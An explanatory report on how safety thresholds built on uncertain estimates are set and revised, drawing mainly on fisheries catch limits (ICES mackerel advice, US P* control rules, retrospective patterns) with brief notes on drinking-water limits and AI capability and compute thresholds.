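# Revising safety thresholds that rest on uncertain estimates

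## What a safety threshold is and what it means to revise one

Each autumn the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), a scientific body that advises governments around the North Atlantic, recommends a maximum mackerel catch for the Northeast Atlantic the following year. The recommended maximum for 2026 was 174,357 tonnes, 70% less than for 2025, according to ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14* (2025). For 2027 it doubled to 352,938 tonnes, as Strong reported in *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase* (2026).

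A safety threshold is a level at which an activity must stop or a protection must start. Examples include a catch limit for mackerel, the highest concentration of a chemical that a regulator allows in drinking water, and the test result at which an AI developer has promised to add safeguards. Most such thresholds rest on an uncertain underlying estimate of what some system can do or can bear. Nobody can count the mackerel in the sea, for example, so the catch limit depends on an estimate of how many there are. From time to time scientists make a reassessment, which is a fresh estimate from new data, a new model or both. The people responsible for the threshold then have to decide whether to move it, how far and how soon.

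### Three sources of change

A threshold can move because the underlying estimate changes, the regulator chooses a different margin, or society accepts a different amount of risk. The margin is the distance between the best estimate of the dangerous level and the threshold, and it allows for error.

Suppose scientists estimate that each microgram of a contaminant per litre of drinking water causes one extra case of illness per 100,000 people over a lifetime. The government will accept ten extra cases per 100,000, so the best estimate of the highest acceptable concentration is 10 micrograms per litre. The estimate could be wrong, so the regulator divides by two and sets the limit at 5. Each later row of the table changes only the estimated harm per microgram, the accepted number of cases or the number the regulator divides by.

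| | Extra cases per 100,000 for each microgram per litre | Extra cases per 100,000 that the government accepts | Regulator divides by | Limit (micrograms per litre) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| New estimate of harm | 2 | 10 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Wider margin | 1 | 10 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Lower accepted risk | 1 | 5 | 2 | 2.5 |

The limit halves in all three cases, so a water company that learned only the new number could not tell which change had caused it. The cause matters to anyone who wants to contest the revision. More data could show that the contaminant does less harm than the reassessment found. But whether five cases per 100,000 is the right number to accept is a judgement about how much illness to tolerate for cheaper water, which data cannot settle. Choosing a margin takes both evidence and judgement, because researchers can study how uncertain the estimate is,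 but someone still has to decide how much protection against error is enough.

Alongside its mackerel advice for 2026, ICES calculated the chance that various catches would leave the spawning stock (the weight of mature fish) below a danger level in 2027. The chance was 39% with no fishing, 50% with a catch of 174,357 tonnes, 57% with 299,010 tonnes and 65% with 435,390 tonnes. These figures all came from the same assessment, so a government willing to accept a 57% chance could choose 299,010 tonnes without disputing the assessment. The Faroe Islands, Iceland, Norway and the United Kingdom chose that catch, according to the UK government's *Agreed record of fisheries consultations*.

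The Pelagic Advisory Council, which advises the European Union on behalf of the fishing industry and other groups, traced the whole gap between the two catches to one assumption about how many young fish would join the stock (*PelAC MIRIA Statement 2026*, 2026). If that is right, the disagreement was about the underlying estimate, and the four governments were not necessarily accepting more risk with a catch of 299,010 tonnes.

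### Tightening and loosening

Tightening a threshold means making it more protective, and loosening it means making it less protective. These terms are clearer than "up" and "down" because lowering a number can do either. A lower catch limit protects fish better, but a lower capital requirement protects depositors less because it lets a bank hold less of its own money against losses.

Whether a revision looks like an increase or a cut also depends on the baseline. On the day that Strong reported that the fishing industry had welcomed an increase in mackerel, NewsIreland.EU's *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch* (2026) reported the same advice as an 11% cut. Both descriptions are accurate. The advised catch for 2027 is 102% above the advice for 2026 and about 18% above the limit that the four governments had set for 2026, but it is 11% below the roughly 400,000 tonnes that fleets were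 likely to land that year. In this report, "tightening" and "loosening" describe a change from a threshold's own previous value. By that measure the 2027 advice was a loosening, even though fleets would have to fish less to comply with it.

### Probability terms

An estimate is of limited use without some indication of how wrong it might be. A probability distribution provides this by giving the possible values of an unknown quantity and how likely each is.

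A traveller wants to weigh a full suitcase on an old bathroom scale because the airline charges a fee above 23 kg. Before weighing it, the traveller might think any weight between 15 and 27 kg plausible. The scale then reads 21 kg, and the traveller knows from experience that it can be off by a kilogram or so. After seeing the reading, the traveller should hold the posterior, which is the probability distribution over an unknown quantity given the evidence. It is much narrower than the earlier guess, but it still leaves some uncertainty about the weight.

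The standard deviation measures that width. For a bell-shaped distribution, the truth has about a two-in-three chance of lying within one standard deviation of the centre. Suppose the traveller's posterior is centred at 21 kg with a standard deviation of 1 kg. A quantile is the value that the unknown quantity has a stated probability of falling below. The 95% quantile of a bell-shaped distribution is about 1.65 standard deviations above the centre, here 22.65 kg, so the case has a 95% chance of weighing less than that. The chance that it weighs more than 23 kg is about 2%.

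A traveller who will accept a 5% chance of paying the fee can therefore pack until the best estimate reaches 21.35 kg, which is 1.65 kg below the limit. With a better scale that has a standard deviation of 0.5 kg, the same traveller could pack to about 22.2 kg. Someone who kept the old scale but accepted a 20% chance of the fee could also pack to about 22.2 kg.

ICES uses the same reasoning, and the same 1.65, for mackerel. Its danger level, Blim, is the smallest spawning stock that in the past still produced good numbers of young fish, about 3.07 million tonnes. Above it stands a precautionary level, Bpa, from the formula

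Bpa = Blim × exp(1.65 × σ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the estimated stock size in proportional terms. At 0.179 it amounts to an error of roughly 18%. The formula multiplies Blim by about 1.34 and gives 4.12 million tonnes. When the best estimate of the stock equals Bpa, there is about a 5% chance that the true stock is below Blim.

If better surveys halved σ, Bpa would fall to about 3.56 million tonnes. If managers instead accepted a 10% chance of error, the multiplier would fall from 1.65 to 1.28 and Bpa to about 3.86 million tonnes. Either change would loosen the threshold. The regulator in the drinking-water example picked a margin directly, whereas here the margin depends on both the uncertainty and the accepted risk, so a change in either one widens or narrows it.

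It also matters which threshold a source means. Jonassen (2026), in *North Atlantic Mackerel Catch Advice More Than Doubles*, explained the looser advice for 2027 by saying that the spawning stock had risen above the "precautionary limit". Strong gives the new estimate as 3.2 million tonnes. By the 2025 values, that is just above Blim, the danger threshold, but well below Bpa, which includes a safety margin.

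### How a fish count becomes a catch limit

Fisheries are a good place to study revisions because managers make them often and keep records. ICES publishes a mackerel table that goes back to 1987 and, for most years, gives the advised catch, the limit governments set and the amount fleets caught.

Stock assessments begin with data on abundance, biology and catch, according to *State of the Science–Stock Assessments* (2025) from NOAA, the US agency responsible for ocean fisheries. Survey vessels sample the sea according to a statistical plan to track abundance. Observers on boats and samplers at the dock collect information on growth and reproduction, while logbooks, interviews and dockside monitoring provide catch data. Where surveys are missing, scientists can use the catch rates of fishing boats instead, but these can be biased because skippers go where they expect to find fish.

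All of these measurements contain error. For mackerel, one source is a summer survey of the Nordic Seas. The *IESSNS survey report 2026* (2026) gives the survey's abundance index a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the estimate) of 0.17, down from 0.28 the year before. If the index were 100 in both years, the standard deviation would have fallen from 28 to 17. The reason may be more sampling in areas with many fish.

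The data then go into a model, a computer simulation of the population in which fish are born, grow, die of natural causes and are caught. Analysts adjust the simulation until it matches the observations. *Fish Stock Assessment 101* (NOAA Fisheries, 2012) likens this to weather forecasting, where observations calibrate a model of the atmosphere, though a fish model looks months or years ahead. The model produces estimates of the past size of the stock (a population that managers treat as one unit) and of fishing pressure, along with a projection. Assessments are slow and expensive. NOAA completes about 200 a year for more than 500 stocks, so many catch limits rest on estimates that are some years old.

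In the United States, the next step is the overfishing limit (OFL), the best estimate of the most that fleets can catch in a year without overfishing. Scientists calculate it by multiplying the estimated size of the stock by the highest sustainable rate of fishing. If that rate is a tenth of the stock per year, a stock estimated at 10,000 tonnes has an OFL of 1,000 tonnes. Because the true limit is about as likely to be below the estimate as above it, a fleet that caught the full 1,000 tonnes would have roughly even odds of overfishing.

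Scientific advisers therefore subtract a margin to reach the acceptable biological catch (ABC), which may never exceed the OFL. According to NOAA Fisheries' *Frequent Questions*, the size of this margin depends on the scientific uncertainty and on the risk preferences of the regional council that manages the fishery. The council writes down its policy beforehand as a decision rule, a formula that turns an estimate into a threshold. For well-studied stocks, the Gulf Council's *Acceptable Biological Catch control rule* treats the OFL as a probability distribution and has the council choose an acceptable chance of overfishing, written P*. The ABC is then the P* quantile of that distribution. If the OFL of 1,000 tonnes had a standard deviation of 200 tonnes, a P* of 40% would give an ABC of about 950 tonnes and a P* of 30% about 895.

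Managers then set the limit that fleets must obey, called the annual catch limit in US law and the total allowable catch (TAC) more generally. A US council cannot set this limit above the ABC, but can set it lower if, for instance, it doubts it can keep catches within the limit.

ICES has no such power over the governments it advises. It recommends a catch directly, without the American sequence of OFL and ABC, and governments can set a TAC above it. Since 2010 the countries that fish for mackerel have declared their own quotas, and their combined catches have exceeded the advice by an average of 39%, according to ICES. Four of them set a total of 299,010 tonnes for 2026, which was 71% above the advice. In October 2026 all six parties, now including the European Union and Greenland, agreed on a 2027 TAC that matches the advice, but they had still not agreed how to share it, Fishnews reported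 in *По атлантической скумбрии назначили общую квоту* (in Russian). The catch limit that governments set can therefore change by a quite different amount from the scientific advice.

### Thresholds for AI models

AI governance has adopted two kinds of threshold. A capability threshold is a level of ability in an AI model at which its developer has said stronger safeguards are required, such as being able to give real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The estimate of a model's ability comes from tests, which can miss abilities the model has. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a model falls under a legal or agreed duty; the European Union's AI Act contains one. Developers can count computation fairly precisely, but it is uncertain what a model trained with that much computation will be able to do, and this changes as developers learn to get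 more out of the same amount. Computation is therefore easier to measure than capability, but it is a less direct measure of danger.

### What a revision has to settle

Whoever first sets a threshold has to decide how wide a margin to keep, which depends on how uncertain the estimate is and whether it would be worse to be too strict or too lax. After a reassessment, they also have to decide how far to move the threshold. Moving it with every new number would cause needless changes, since a single survey may be a fluke, but hardly moving it would leave it based on an estimate that the evidence no longer supports.

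Some revisions are far larger than the change in the evidence seems to warrant. Between the two mackerel assessments, the estimate of the current spawning stock rose about 17%, from 2.74 to 3.2 million tonnes, but the advised catch doubled. Such jumps need explaining, partly because the people affected may suspect that someone made a mistake. Once a change is due, someone must also decide how quickly to make it. An immediate cut in the catch protects the fish right away but may put boats out of business. A phase-in, which applies the revision in steps over a set period, gives boat owners time to adjust, but in the meantime the fleet catches more than it should according to the best current estimate.

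## Setting the first threshold: how wide a margin

A threshold set above the level the system can bear allows harm, while one set below it makes people give up fish, cheaper water or useful products without gaining any safety. Nobody knows the true level exactly, so any threshold could be too high or too low, and the right margin depends on how serious each error would be compared with the other.

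### The quantile rule

Call the true safe level S and the threshold T. Suppose that each unit by which T exceeds S costs k times as much as each unit by which T falls short of it. The expected cost of a threshold is then

k × E[max(T − S, 0)] + E[max(S − T, 0)]

where E is the average over the posterior for S.

To find the lowest cost, consider raising T by one small unit. If S is below T, the extra unit does harm and costs k. If S is above T, the extra unit allows some harmless activity and saves 1. Raising the threshold is therefore worthwhile until the two expected amounts are equal:

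k × P(S < T) = 1 − P(S < T), which gives P(S < T) = 1/(k + 1)

If each unit by which the threshold exceeds the safe level is k times as bad as each unit by which it falls short, the best threshold is the 1/(k + 1) quantile of the posterior for the safe level. When k is 9, the regulator should accept a 10% chance that the threshold is too high.

Suppose the posterior for S is lognormal with a median of 100. The true level is then equally likely to be above or below 100, and the logarithm of S has a bell-shaped distribution. This shape suits quantities that cannot be negative and that scientists tend to misjudge by a percentage. If the standard deviation on the log scale (σ) is 0.5, there is about a two-in-three chance that S lies between 61 and 165, and the 10% quantile is 100 × exp(−1.28 × 0.5), or about 53. The table gives the best threshold for other values of σ and k.

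| σ | k = 1 (50% quantile) | k = 4 (20%) | k = 9 (10%) | k = 19 (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100 | 78 | 68 | 61 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 66 | 53 | 44 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 51 | 36 | 27 |

If setting the threshold too high is as bad as setting it too low, the best threshold is the median of the estimate, however uncertain the estimate is. Uncertainty justifies a margin only when one error is worse than the other.

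The median is 100 in every row, yet for k = 9 the threshold ranges from 36 to 68. Better data can therefore loosen a threshold even if the median stays the same. If the data cut σ from 0.5 to 0.3, the threshold rises from 53 to 68, or by 29%. If the same data also lowered the median from 100 to 80, the best threshold would be about 54, still slightly looser than before. A fishing fleet therefore cannot conclude from a higher catch limit that there are more fish, nor can an AI developer that relaxes a margin after better tests conclude that the level itself is higher. The rule also gives fishing companies a reason to pay for surveys, since a more precise estimate allows a larger catch on average.

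The calculation assumes that harm grows in proportion to the excess. That may be wrong for a fish stock that can collapse, where the second thousand tonnes over the safe catch could do more damage than the first. The threshold should then be lower than the quantile rule gives. Estimating k is also hard, because it requires comparing things like the future of a fish stock with this year's wages. The two fisheries systems below avoid this problem by setting a probability directly.

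### Accepted probabilities in US fisheries

The P* rule in US fisheries is the quantile rule without explicit weights for the two kinds of error. The true OFL is the unknown safe level, and P*, the chance of overfishing that a council accepts, replaces 1/(k + 1). Privitera-Johnson and Punt (2019) explain in *Leveraging scientific uncertainty in fisheries management for estimating among-assessment variation* that each council's scientific committee determines the distribution of the OFL, including σ, and the managers decide how much risk to tolerate. Federal rules cap P* at 0.5, so a council must in effect treat a tonne of overfishing as at least as bad as a tonne of forgone catch.

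Any choice of P* implies a cost ratio, k = 1/P* − 1. According to the Gulf Council's *Inventory of ABC Control Rule Tier Systems*, the Pacific Fishery Management Council, which manages fisheries off the US West Coast, considers no P* above 0.45, where the ratio is only 1.2. Limits for marine mammals are more cautious. According to *A meta-analytic approach to quantifying scientific uncertainty in stock assessments* (Ralston, Punt and colleagues, 2011), the International Whaling Commission's procedure sets the catch limit for baleen whales near the 40th percentile of a posterior, which implies a ratio of 1.5. A US method for limiting deaths of marine mammals starts from the 20th percentile of the abundance estimate, for a ratio of 4. Converting these choices to cost ratios makes them easier to compare, though the bodies that made them may never have thought in those terms.

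The accepted probability can also vary with the state of the stock. The Mid-Atlantic Council's policy, in federal regulations reproduced by FindLaw, accepts at most a 45% chance of overfishing for a stock at its target size (the size that supports the largest sustainable catch). This limit falls linearly to zero for a stock at a tenth of the target and rises to 49% for one at 1.5 times the target or more. A stock at 55% of its target therefore gets a P* of 22.5%, which implies a cost ratio of 3.4, compared with 1.2 at the target size. Accepting less risk for a depleted stock makes sense if overfishing does it more lasting damage.

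### The ICES precautionary level

ICES uses the same arithmetic in the other direction to set Bpa, its precautionary level for mackerel. It treats the danger level, Blim, as known and the present size of the stock as uncertain, so it puts the margin above Blim.

The 5% chance of error built into Bpa corresponds to a cost ratio of 19, far above the 1.2 implied by a P* of 0.45, but the two ratios concern different events. A council can often correct a year of overfishing by lowering the limit the next year, whereas a stock below Blim may no longer produce enough young fish to recover quickly. It is therefore reasonable to accept much less risk of a stock being below Blim.

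### Why one model understates the uncertainty

Both systems need a value for σ, and the σ from a single stock assessment is usually too small. It measures how far the estimate could be off if the model's assumptions were correct, and leaves out the chance that they are wrong. These assumptions include the model's structure, the choice of data, the weight on each data set and the values of quantities that analysts fix in advance. Natural mortality, the rate at which fish die from causes other than fishing, is often one of those fixed quantities. Ralston and colleagues point out that analysts fix more quantities when they have little data so, perversely, the reported σ is often smaller for poorly known stocks than for well-known ones.

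Pacific whiting is one of the best-studied fish on the US West Coast. Scientists assessed it 15 times in 18 years, and their estimates of the 1985 spawning stock ranged from 1.2 to 5.9 million tonnes.

Ralston and colleagues used disagreements of this kind to measure the missing uncertainty. They collected 81 assessments of 17 West Coast stocks and compared different assessments' estimates for the same stock in the same year. They left out routine updates, which add new data without reconsidering the model. The estimates varied around their average with a σ of 0.36, equivalent to a coefficient of variation of 37%. The latest models gave an average coefficient of variation of 18%. For the shortspine thornyhead, a rockfish, the latest model gave 9%, tied for the smallest of the 17, but the stock's three assessments varied more than those of any other stock, with a σ of 0.92. A large change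 in 2005 came mostly from new information about which sizes of fish the gear catches.

A catch limit also depends on a fishing rate and a forecast, which add errors. Privitera-Johnson and Punt therefore compared overfishing limits (OFLs) directly. Using 18 assessments of seven West Coast stocks, they projected the OFL one year ahead from each year between 1994 and 2008. The σ of the OFL was 0.45 when they allowed for random variation in the number of young fish, and 0.56 when they did not. The older method gave only 0.29 for the same 18 assessments, so most of the difference came from measuring the catch limit instead of the stock. When they repeated the older study with newer assessments, 110 in all, its σ rose from 0.36 to 0.40.

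The Pacific Council's scientific committee scaled the 0.45 up to about 0.52, because the seven stocks had varied less than the full set of 17, and then rounded to 0.5 for its best-studied stocks. The old value had been 0.36. The table shows the ABC as a percentage of the OFL for each σ. The last column is for comparison only, since a council would rarely accept so little risk for a healthy stock.

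| σ | P* = 45% | P* = 40% | P* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 (average within one model) | 98% | 96% | 79% |
| 0.36 (Ralston and colleagues) | 96% | 91% | 63% |
| 0.50 (Pacific Council's later value) | 94% | 88% | 53% |

Raising σ from 0.36 to 0.50 tightened the limit by about two percentage points at a P* of 45%, although no estimate of fish numbers changed. The effect is small because a quantile close to the median hardly moves when the distribution widens. A more cautious rule, with a lower P*, depends much more on an accurate σ. If the true σ is 0.36 and a council uses 0.18, a rule intended to allow a 10% chance of overfishing actually allows 26%, while one intended to allow 40% allows 45%.

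The ICES level for mackerel is a cautious rule of this sort, and its σ of 0.179 is close to the average that Ralston and colleagues found within single models. If the true σ were 0.36, a stock estimated to be exactly at Bpa would have a 21% chance of being below Blim instead of 5%. Bpa would have to be about 5.6 million tonnes to bring the chance back to 5%. This calculation probably overstates the problem, since a change of model can move the stock estimate and Blim together. Both rose when scientists revised the mackerel model in 2025, mostly because of a new assumption about natural mortality, according to the Marine and Freshwater Research Institute's *Mackerel Scomber scombrus* (2025). The 0.36 figure also comes from West Coast stocks and may not suit an Atlantic fish.

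Variation differs a great deal between regions. Bi, Collier and Mann's study of stocks around the world, *How consistent is the advice from stock assessments?* (2022), found that the coefficient of variation for overfishing limits ranged from 17% in European countries outside the EU to 107% for Pacific Ocean pelagic stocks (fish of the open water). Longer gaps between assessments generally went with larger differences. A single σ for every fishery would therefore be far too large for some and too small for others.

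Even these figures are best read as minimums, as both Ralston's team and Bi's recommend. Successive assessments reuse much of the same data and often the same assumptions. If all assessments of a stock use the same wrong rate of natural mortality, their estimates can agree closely and all be wrong.

### Choosing among several estimates

Even a wide enough σ does not protect a regulator who picks the most favourable of several estimates. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that choosing the option with the highest estimated value leads to disappointment on average, even if each estimate is unbiased, because the top option usually leads partly by chance.

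Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the chosen option's estimate is, on average, at least as high as its true value. The chosen option has the highest estimate, so its estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option. Its true value is at most that of the truly best option. Estimate minus true value is therefore at least as large for the chosen option as for the truly best one. For the truly best option, this difference averages zero because the estimates are unbiased, so for the chosen option it must average zero or more.

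Smith and Winkler found that when options are equally good and their estimates have independent errors of the same size, the average disappointment is 0.56 standard deviations when choosing between two options, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten. The disappointment is smaller when one option is clearly better, because luck then has less effect on the choice. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixed a simulation error that had overstated this reduction. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, rather than the 0.22 first reported.

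Setting a safety threshold can mean choosing among competing estimates of the same safe level. Suppose the true level is 100 and three teams estimate it independently, each with a standard deviation of 20. The highest of the three estimates will average 117, and with ten teams the highest will average 131.

A margin wide enough for one estimate is too narrow for the highest of several. A regulator who accepts a 10% chance of setting the threshold above the true level would subtract 1.28 standard deviations, or about 26, from a single estimate. Subtracting the same 26 from the highest of three estimates raises that chance to 27% (1 − 0.9³), because any of the three could be more than 26 too high. With ten estimates, the chance is 65%.

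The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) emphasises that an optimizer subject to the curse may still have chosen well. An investor who picks the project with the highest estimate may still have the best project, despite overestimating what it will earn. A regulator is in a worse position because the estimate sets the threshold, so an overestimate permits too much of the activity.

Real estimates are rarely independent. Several models of one fish stock typically share survey data, and Smith and Winkler found that shared errors reduce the disappointment that comes from choosing the highest estimate. Shared errors do not make the estimates more accurate, though, since a biased survey would bias every model's estimate. Bi and colleagues found little sign that fisheries assessments were too high or too low overall, but later assessments tended to move extreme estimates towards the average.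 An unusually high estimate therefore deserves a wider margin than an ordinary one, even if nobody chose it for being high.

Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with prior probabilities, which describe what was plausible before the analysis. This pulls extreme estimates toward more plausible values before anyone chooses among them. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the prior probabilities, and it is often unclear where they should come from. A simpler precaution is to decide which estimate to use before seeing the results, or to average them all.

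### Value judgements in the margin

Critics can object that a margin lets scientists make a political decision without saying so. A fishing community told that its catch limit is 25% lower "to account for uncertainty" may take the reduction for a scientific finding, although part of it reflects someone's view of how to weigh jobs against fish.

This is a good objection to fixed percentages. For some stocks without an assessment, the Gulf Council by default sets the ABC at 75% of the OFL. That would mean a 21% chance of overfishing for a stock with a σ of 0.36, and a 42% chance for one with a σ of 1.44, which the Pacific Council has used for stocks with very little data. The same percentage can reflect very different attitudes to risk, and nobody can tell from the 75% which one the council intended.

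Stating a probability shows how much risk has been judged acceptable. The Mid-Atlantic Fishery Management Council's *Risk policy framework* defines its risk policy as the acceptable probability of overfishing at a given stock size, and keeps this separate from the scientific uncertainty, so people can see when the policy changes. An earlier federal notice on govinfo gives the accepted probability as 40% for a typical stock at or above its target size, while the current rules accept 45% at the target. With a σ of 0.36, that change alone would raise the ABC by about 5%. Conservation groups could oppose it as a decision to take more risk, without disputing the science.

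The separation is incomplete because choosing σ also takes judgement. By default, the Pacific Council doubled σ for stocks with moderate data and quadrupled it for those with poor data. According to the Gulf Council's inventory, no formal analysis supported those multiples. A committee that wanted a lower catch could choose a larger σ without changing P*.

A stated probability can also be wrong. Mazur, Cadrin and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Alternative Harvest Control Rules for New England Groundfish*, tested a version of P* and three other decision rules on simulated cod and haddock, running each scenario 1,000 times. In one scenario, the natural mortality of cod doubled while the assessment model still used the old rate. All four rules led to overfishing, and the stock did not recover. In another, the model was wrong about how readily the survey caught haddock, so it underestimated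 the stock and catches were lower than necessary. How often overfishing occurred depended more on which assumption was wrong than on which rule managers used.

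## Deciding how far new evidence should move the estimate

A new survey or toxicity study rarely produces exactly the estimate that a threshold is already based on. The usual way to combine the two estimates is a weighted average that gives more weight to the more precise one.

### Weighting old and new evidence

Suppose scientists estimate the safe level of an activity at 100, with a standard deviation of 20, and a new, independent measurement gives 60. If both have bell-shaped errors, each gets a weight w equal to one divided by the square of its standard deviation, and

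new estimate = (w_old × old estimate + w_new × measurement) / (w_old + w_new)

new standard deviation = 1 / √(w_old + w_new)

If the measurement also has a standard deviation of 20, it gets the same weight as the old estimate, and the posterior is 80, with a standard deviation of 14. If the measurement has a standard deviation of 40, it gets a quarter of the old estimate's weight, and the posterior is 92, with a standard deviation of 18.

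A regulator who accepts a 10% chance of setting the threshold too high subtracts 1.28 standard deviations from the estimate.

| New measurement | Posterior | Threshold (10% quantile) |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 100 ± 20 | 74 |
| 60 ± 20 | 80 ± 14 | 62 |
| 60 ± 40 | 92 ± 18 | 69 |
| 85 ± 20 | 92.5 ± 14 | 74 |
| 100 ± 20 | 100 ± 14 | 82 |

A measurement of 60 ± 20 lowers the estimate by 20% but the threshold by only 17%, because it also reduces the uncertainty and therefore the margin. A measurement of 85 is lower than scientists expected but leaves the threshold unchanged.

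*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, based on an experiment and a study of betting and financial markets. A committee with the same habit would revise its estimate too much after one noisy survey and too little after an excellent one.

The formula avoids both errors only if the standard deviations are right, and those from a single stock assessment are usually too small. If the old estimate of 100 really had a standard deviation of 40, the measurement of 60 ± 20 should bring it down to 68 instead of 80. An agency that is overconfident in its old estimate will revise it too slowly and keep too narrow a margin.

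### Why the direction of a revision should be unpredictable

When scientists use evidence correctly, their current estimate equals the average of the estimates they might hold after the next measurement, weighted by how likely they think each result is. If their best estimate is 100, they should expect the measurement to be about 100. The result may raise or lower their estimate, but the revised estimate is still 100 on average. If they expected the measurement to lower the estimate to 90 on average, they would already have reason to lower it to 90.

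A long run of revisions in the same direction, like the one for summer flounder, suggests an error that nobody has corrected. If increases and decreases are equally likely, five revisions in a row will all go the same way only one time in 16. This reasoning applies only to revisions of the same quantity, such as successive estimates of the 2020 stock. Estimates of the current year's stock will fall every year if the stock is shrinking, even if the estimates are accurate.

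Increases and decreases in an estimate are not always equally likely. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, describe a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe. If the chance of a gaffe is 10% a day and five days remain, he has a 59% chance of winning. Each day without a gaffe raises this, to 66%, 73%, 81% and 90%, while a gaffe would cut it to zero. An observer who revises upward four days in a row has made no mistake, because the small chance of a large fall balances the likely small rise. Similarly, confidence in a machine can reasonably rise gradually with each year without an accident.

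A threshold can move in a predictable direction even though changes in the estimate behind it should be unpredictable. The threshold in the table starts at 74 but will average 82 after a measurement with a standard deviation of 20, because the estimate stays at 100 on average while the margin shrinks. When the true safe level is fixed, a cautious threshold should tend to loosen as evidence accumulates, so a series of small loosenings is not by itself a sign that a regulator has given in to industry.

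### Testing whether revisions are too large or too small

Augenblick and Rabin also show how to test the size of revisions. For a yes-or-no question, they measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the probability that a person gives to "yes". This measure is highest when p is 50% and zero when the person is certain. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in p. If the person updates correctly, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

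Suppose a committee thinks there is a 25% chance that a chemical is harmful at its current limit. It commissions a study that gives the right answer 75% of the time, whether or not the chemical is harmful. The study has a 37.5% chance of reporting harm. The table compares three committees, one that knows the study's accuracy, one that thinks it is 60% and underreacts, and one that thinks it is 90% and overreacts.

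| Accuracy the committee assumes | Belief after a report of harm | Belief after a report of no harm | Expected movement | Expected reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 33% | 18% | 0.006 | 0.011 |
| 75% (correct) | 50% | 10% | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| 90% | 75% | 4% | 0.122 | 0.096 |

The overreacting committee moves its probabilities 28% more than its gain in certainty justifies, and the underreacting committee moves its probabilities about half as much as it should. An outsider who knew no chemistry could discover this from a long record of each committee's stated probabilities.

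Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters' estimates moved 20% too much. Forecasters whose estimates moved a lot on one question tended to show the same pattern on others, which suggests a stable habit. Prices on a large sports betting exchange passed the test after the researchers removed rapid fluctuations that looked like trading noise.

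The expected squared revision to a numerical estimate equals the expected fall in its variance (the square of the standard deviation). A measurement that cuts the standard deviation from 20 to 14 roughly halves the variance, from 400 to about 200, so a typical revision is about 14, the square root of 200. The fall from 100 to 80 is somewhat larger than this but not unusual. If an agency's estimate of a fixed quantity jumps by 30 at every reassessment while its stated standard deviation stays near 20, the agency is either overreacting to new evidence or understating its uncertainty.

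This works only if the agency publishes its standard deviations. Augenblick and Rabin show that any series of best estimates, however erratic, can be rational if the range of possible values is wide enough. Outsiders will also find it easier to catch an agency that overreacts than one that is slow to respond, because one long series of changes can be enough to show that an agency revises its estimates too much, but no single series of tiny changes can prove that it revises them too little.

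### Retrospective patterns in fisheries

Fisheries scientists can check for one-sided revisions without waiting years for new assessments. They remove the latest year of data, refit the model and record its estimate for the last remaining year. They then remove another year and repeat. They compare each estimate with the full-data estimate for the same year. Normally the differences should vary randomly, according to ICES's *Call for participants to workshop on catch forecasts from biased assessments (WKFORBIAS)* (2019), but for some stocks they are consistently positive or consistently negative. Such a retrospective pattern means that each new year of data has pushed the estimates in the same direction.

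The usual measure is Mohn's rho, the average relative difference between the two sets of estimates:

ρ = average of (estimate without later data ÷ estimate with all data − 1)

Here is an example with three years removed and stock sizes in thousands of tonnes.

| Year | Estimate without later data | Estimate with all data | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 130 | 100 | +0.30 |
| 2023 | 110 | 88 | +0.25 |
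| 2024 | 96 | 80 | +0.20 |

Rho is 0.25, so the model's first estimate for a year has been 25% higher, on average, than its later estimate for the same year. A negative rho would mean that the first estimates had been lower on average.

A positive rho can hide overfishing. Legault (2009), in *Report of the Retrospective Working Group*, describes a stock that every new assessment overestimates. Managers set a catch that would be safe for a stock of that size, and the next assessment, which is also too high, makes it look as if they met their target. Scientists discover the overfishing only later, after managers have set more catches in the same way. A wide margin may not help, because the whole distribution may lie above the true value, in which case even a catch at the 1% quantile could be too high.

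The most common warning values come from simulations in *Looking in the rear-view mirror* (Hurtado-Ferro and colleagues, 2015). For spawning stock size, a rho below −0.15 or above 0.20 is a warning for long-lived species, as is a rho below −0.22 or above 0.30 for short-lived ones. The example's rho of 0.25 would be a warning for a fish that lives 30 years but not for one that lives nine.

Fixed limits on Mohn's rho, which measures how much a model's past estimates shift when new data are added, don't account for data quality. In *Detecting significant retrospective patterns in state space fish stock assessment*, Breivik, Aldrin and colleagues (2023) set limits for each stock separately. They fitted a model without the latest five years of data, used it to simulate those years 1,000 times and calculated rho each time. An actual rho outside the middle 95% of the simulated values is unlikely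 to be due to chance. This range was narrower than the standard one for Northeast Arctic cod, which has long data series, and wider for Norwegian coastal cod, which has much less data.

Breivik and colleagues also simulated errors to see which ones rho would reveal. When natural mortality gradually tripled over five years and the model didn't allow for it, the test detected a problem about 88% of the time for Northeast Arctic cod and 97% for coastal cod. The test was little use for detecting wrong assumptions about how noisy the data were. Legault points out that a model that has always used the same wrong rate of natural mortality produces no pattern. A rho near zero is therefore weak evidence that an assessment is right.

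### Correcting the estimate or replacing the model

The simplest response to a retrospective pattern is to divide the latest estimate by 1 + ρ. If the example's model put the 2025 stock at 75,000 tonnes, the corrected figure would be 60,000. This correction assumes that the pattern will continue and that the later estimates are closer to the truth.

Critics reject the second assumption. Rho compares estimates with later estimates from the same model, and nobody knows the true size of the stock. Legault's working group found that a pattern can move estimates away from the truth or towards it, depending on the cause. The main causes are unreported catches and changes in natural mortality or in how readily the survey catches fish. The group could not tell these causes apart even in simulated data with little noise. It recommended treating a strong pattern as grounds for rejecting the model.

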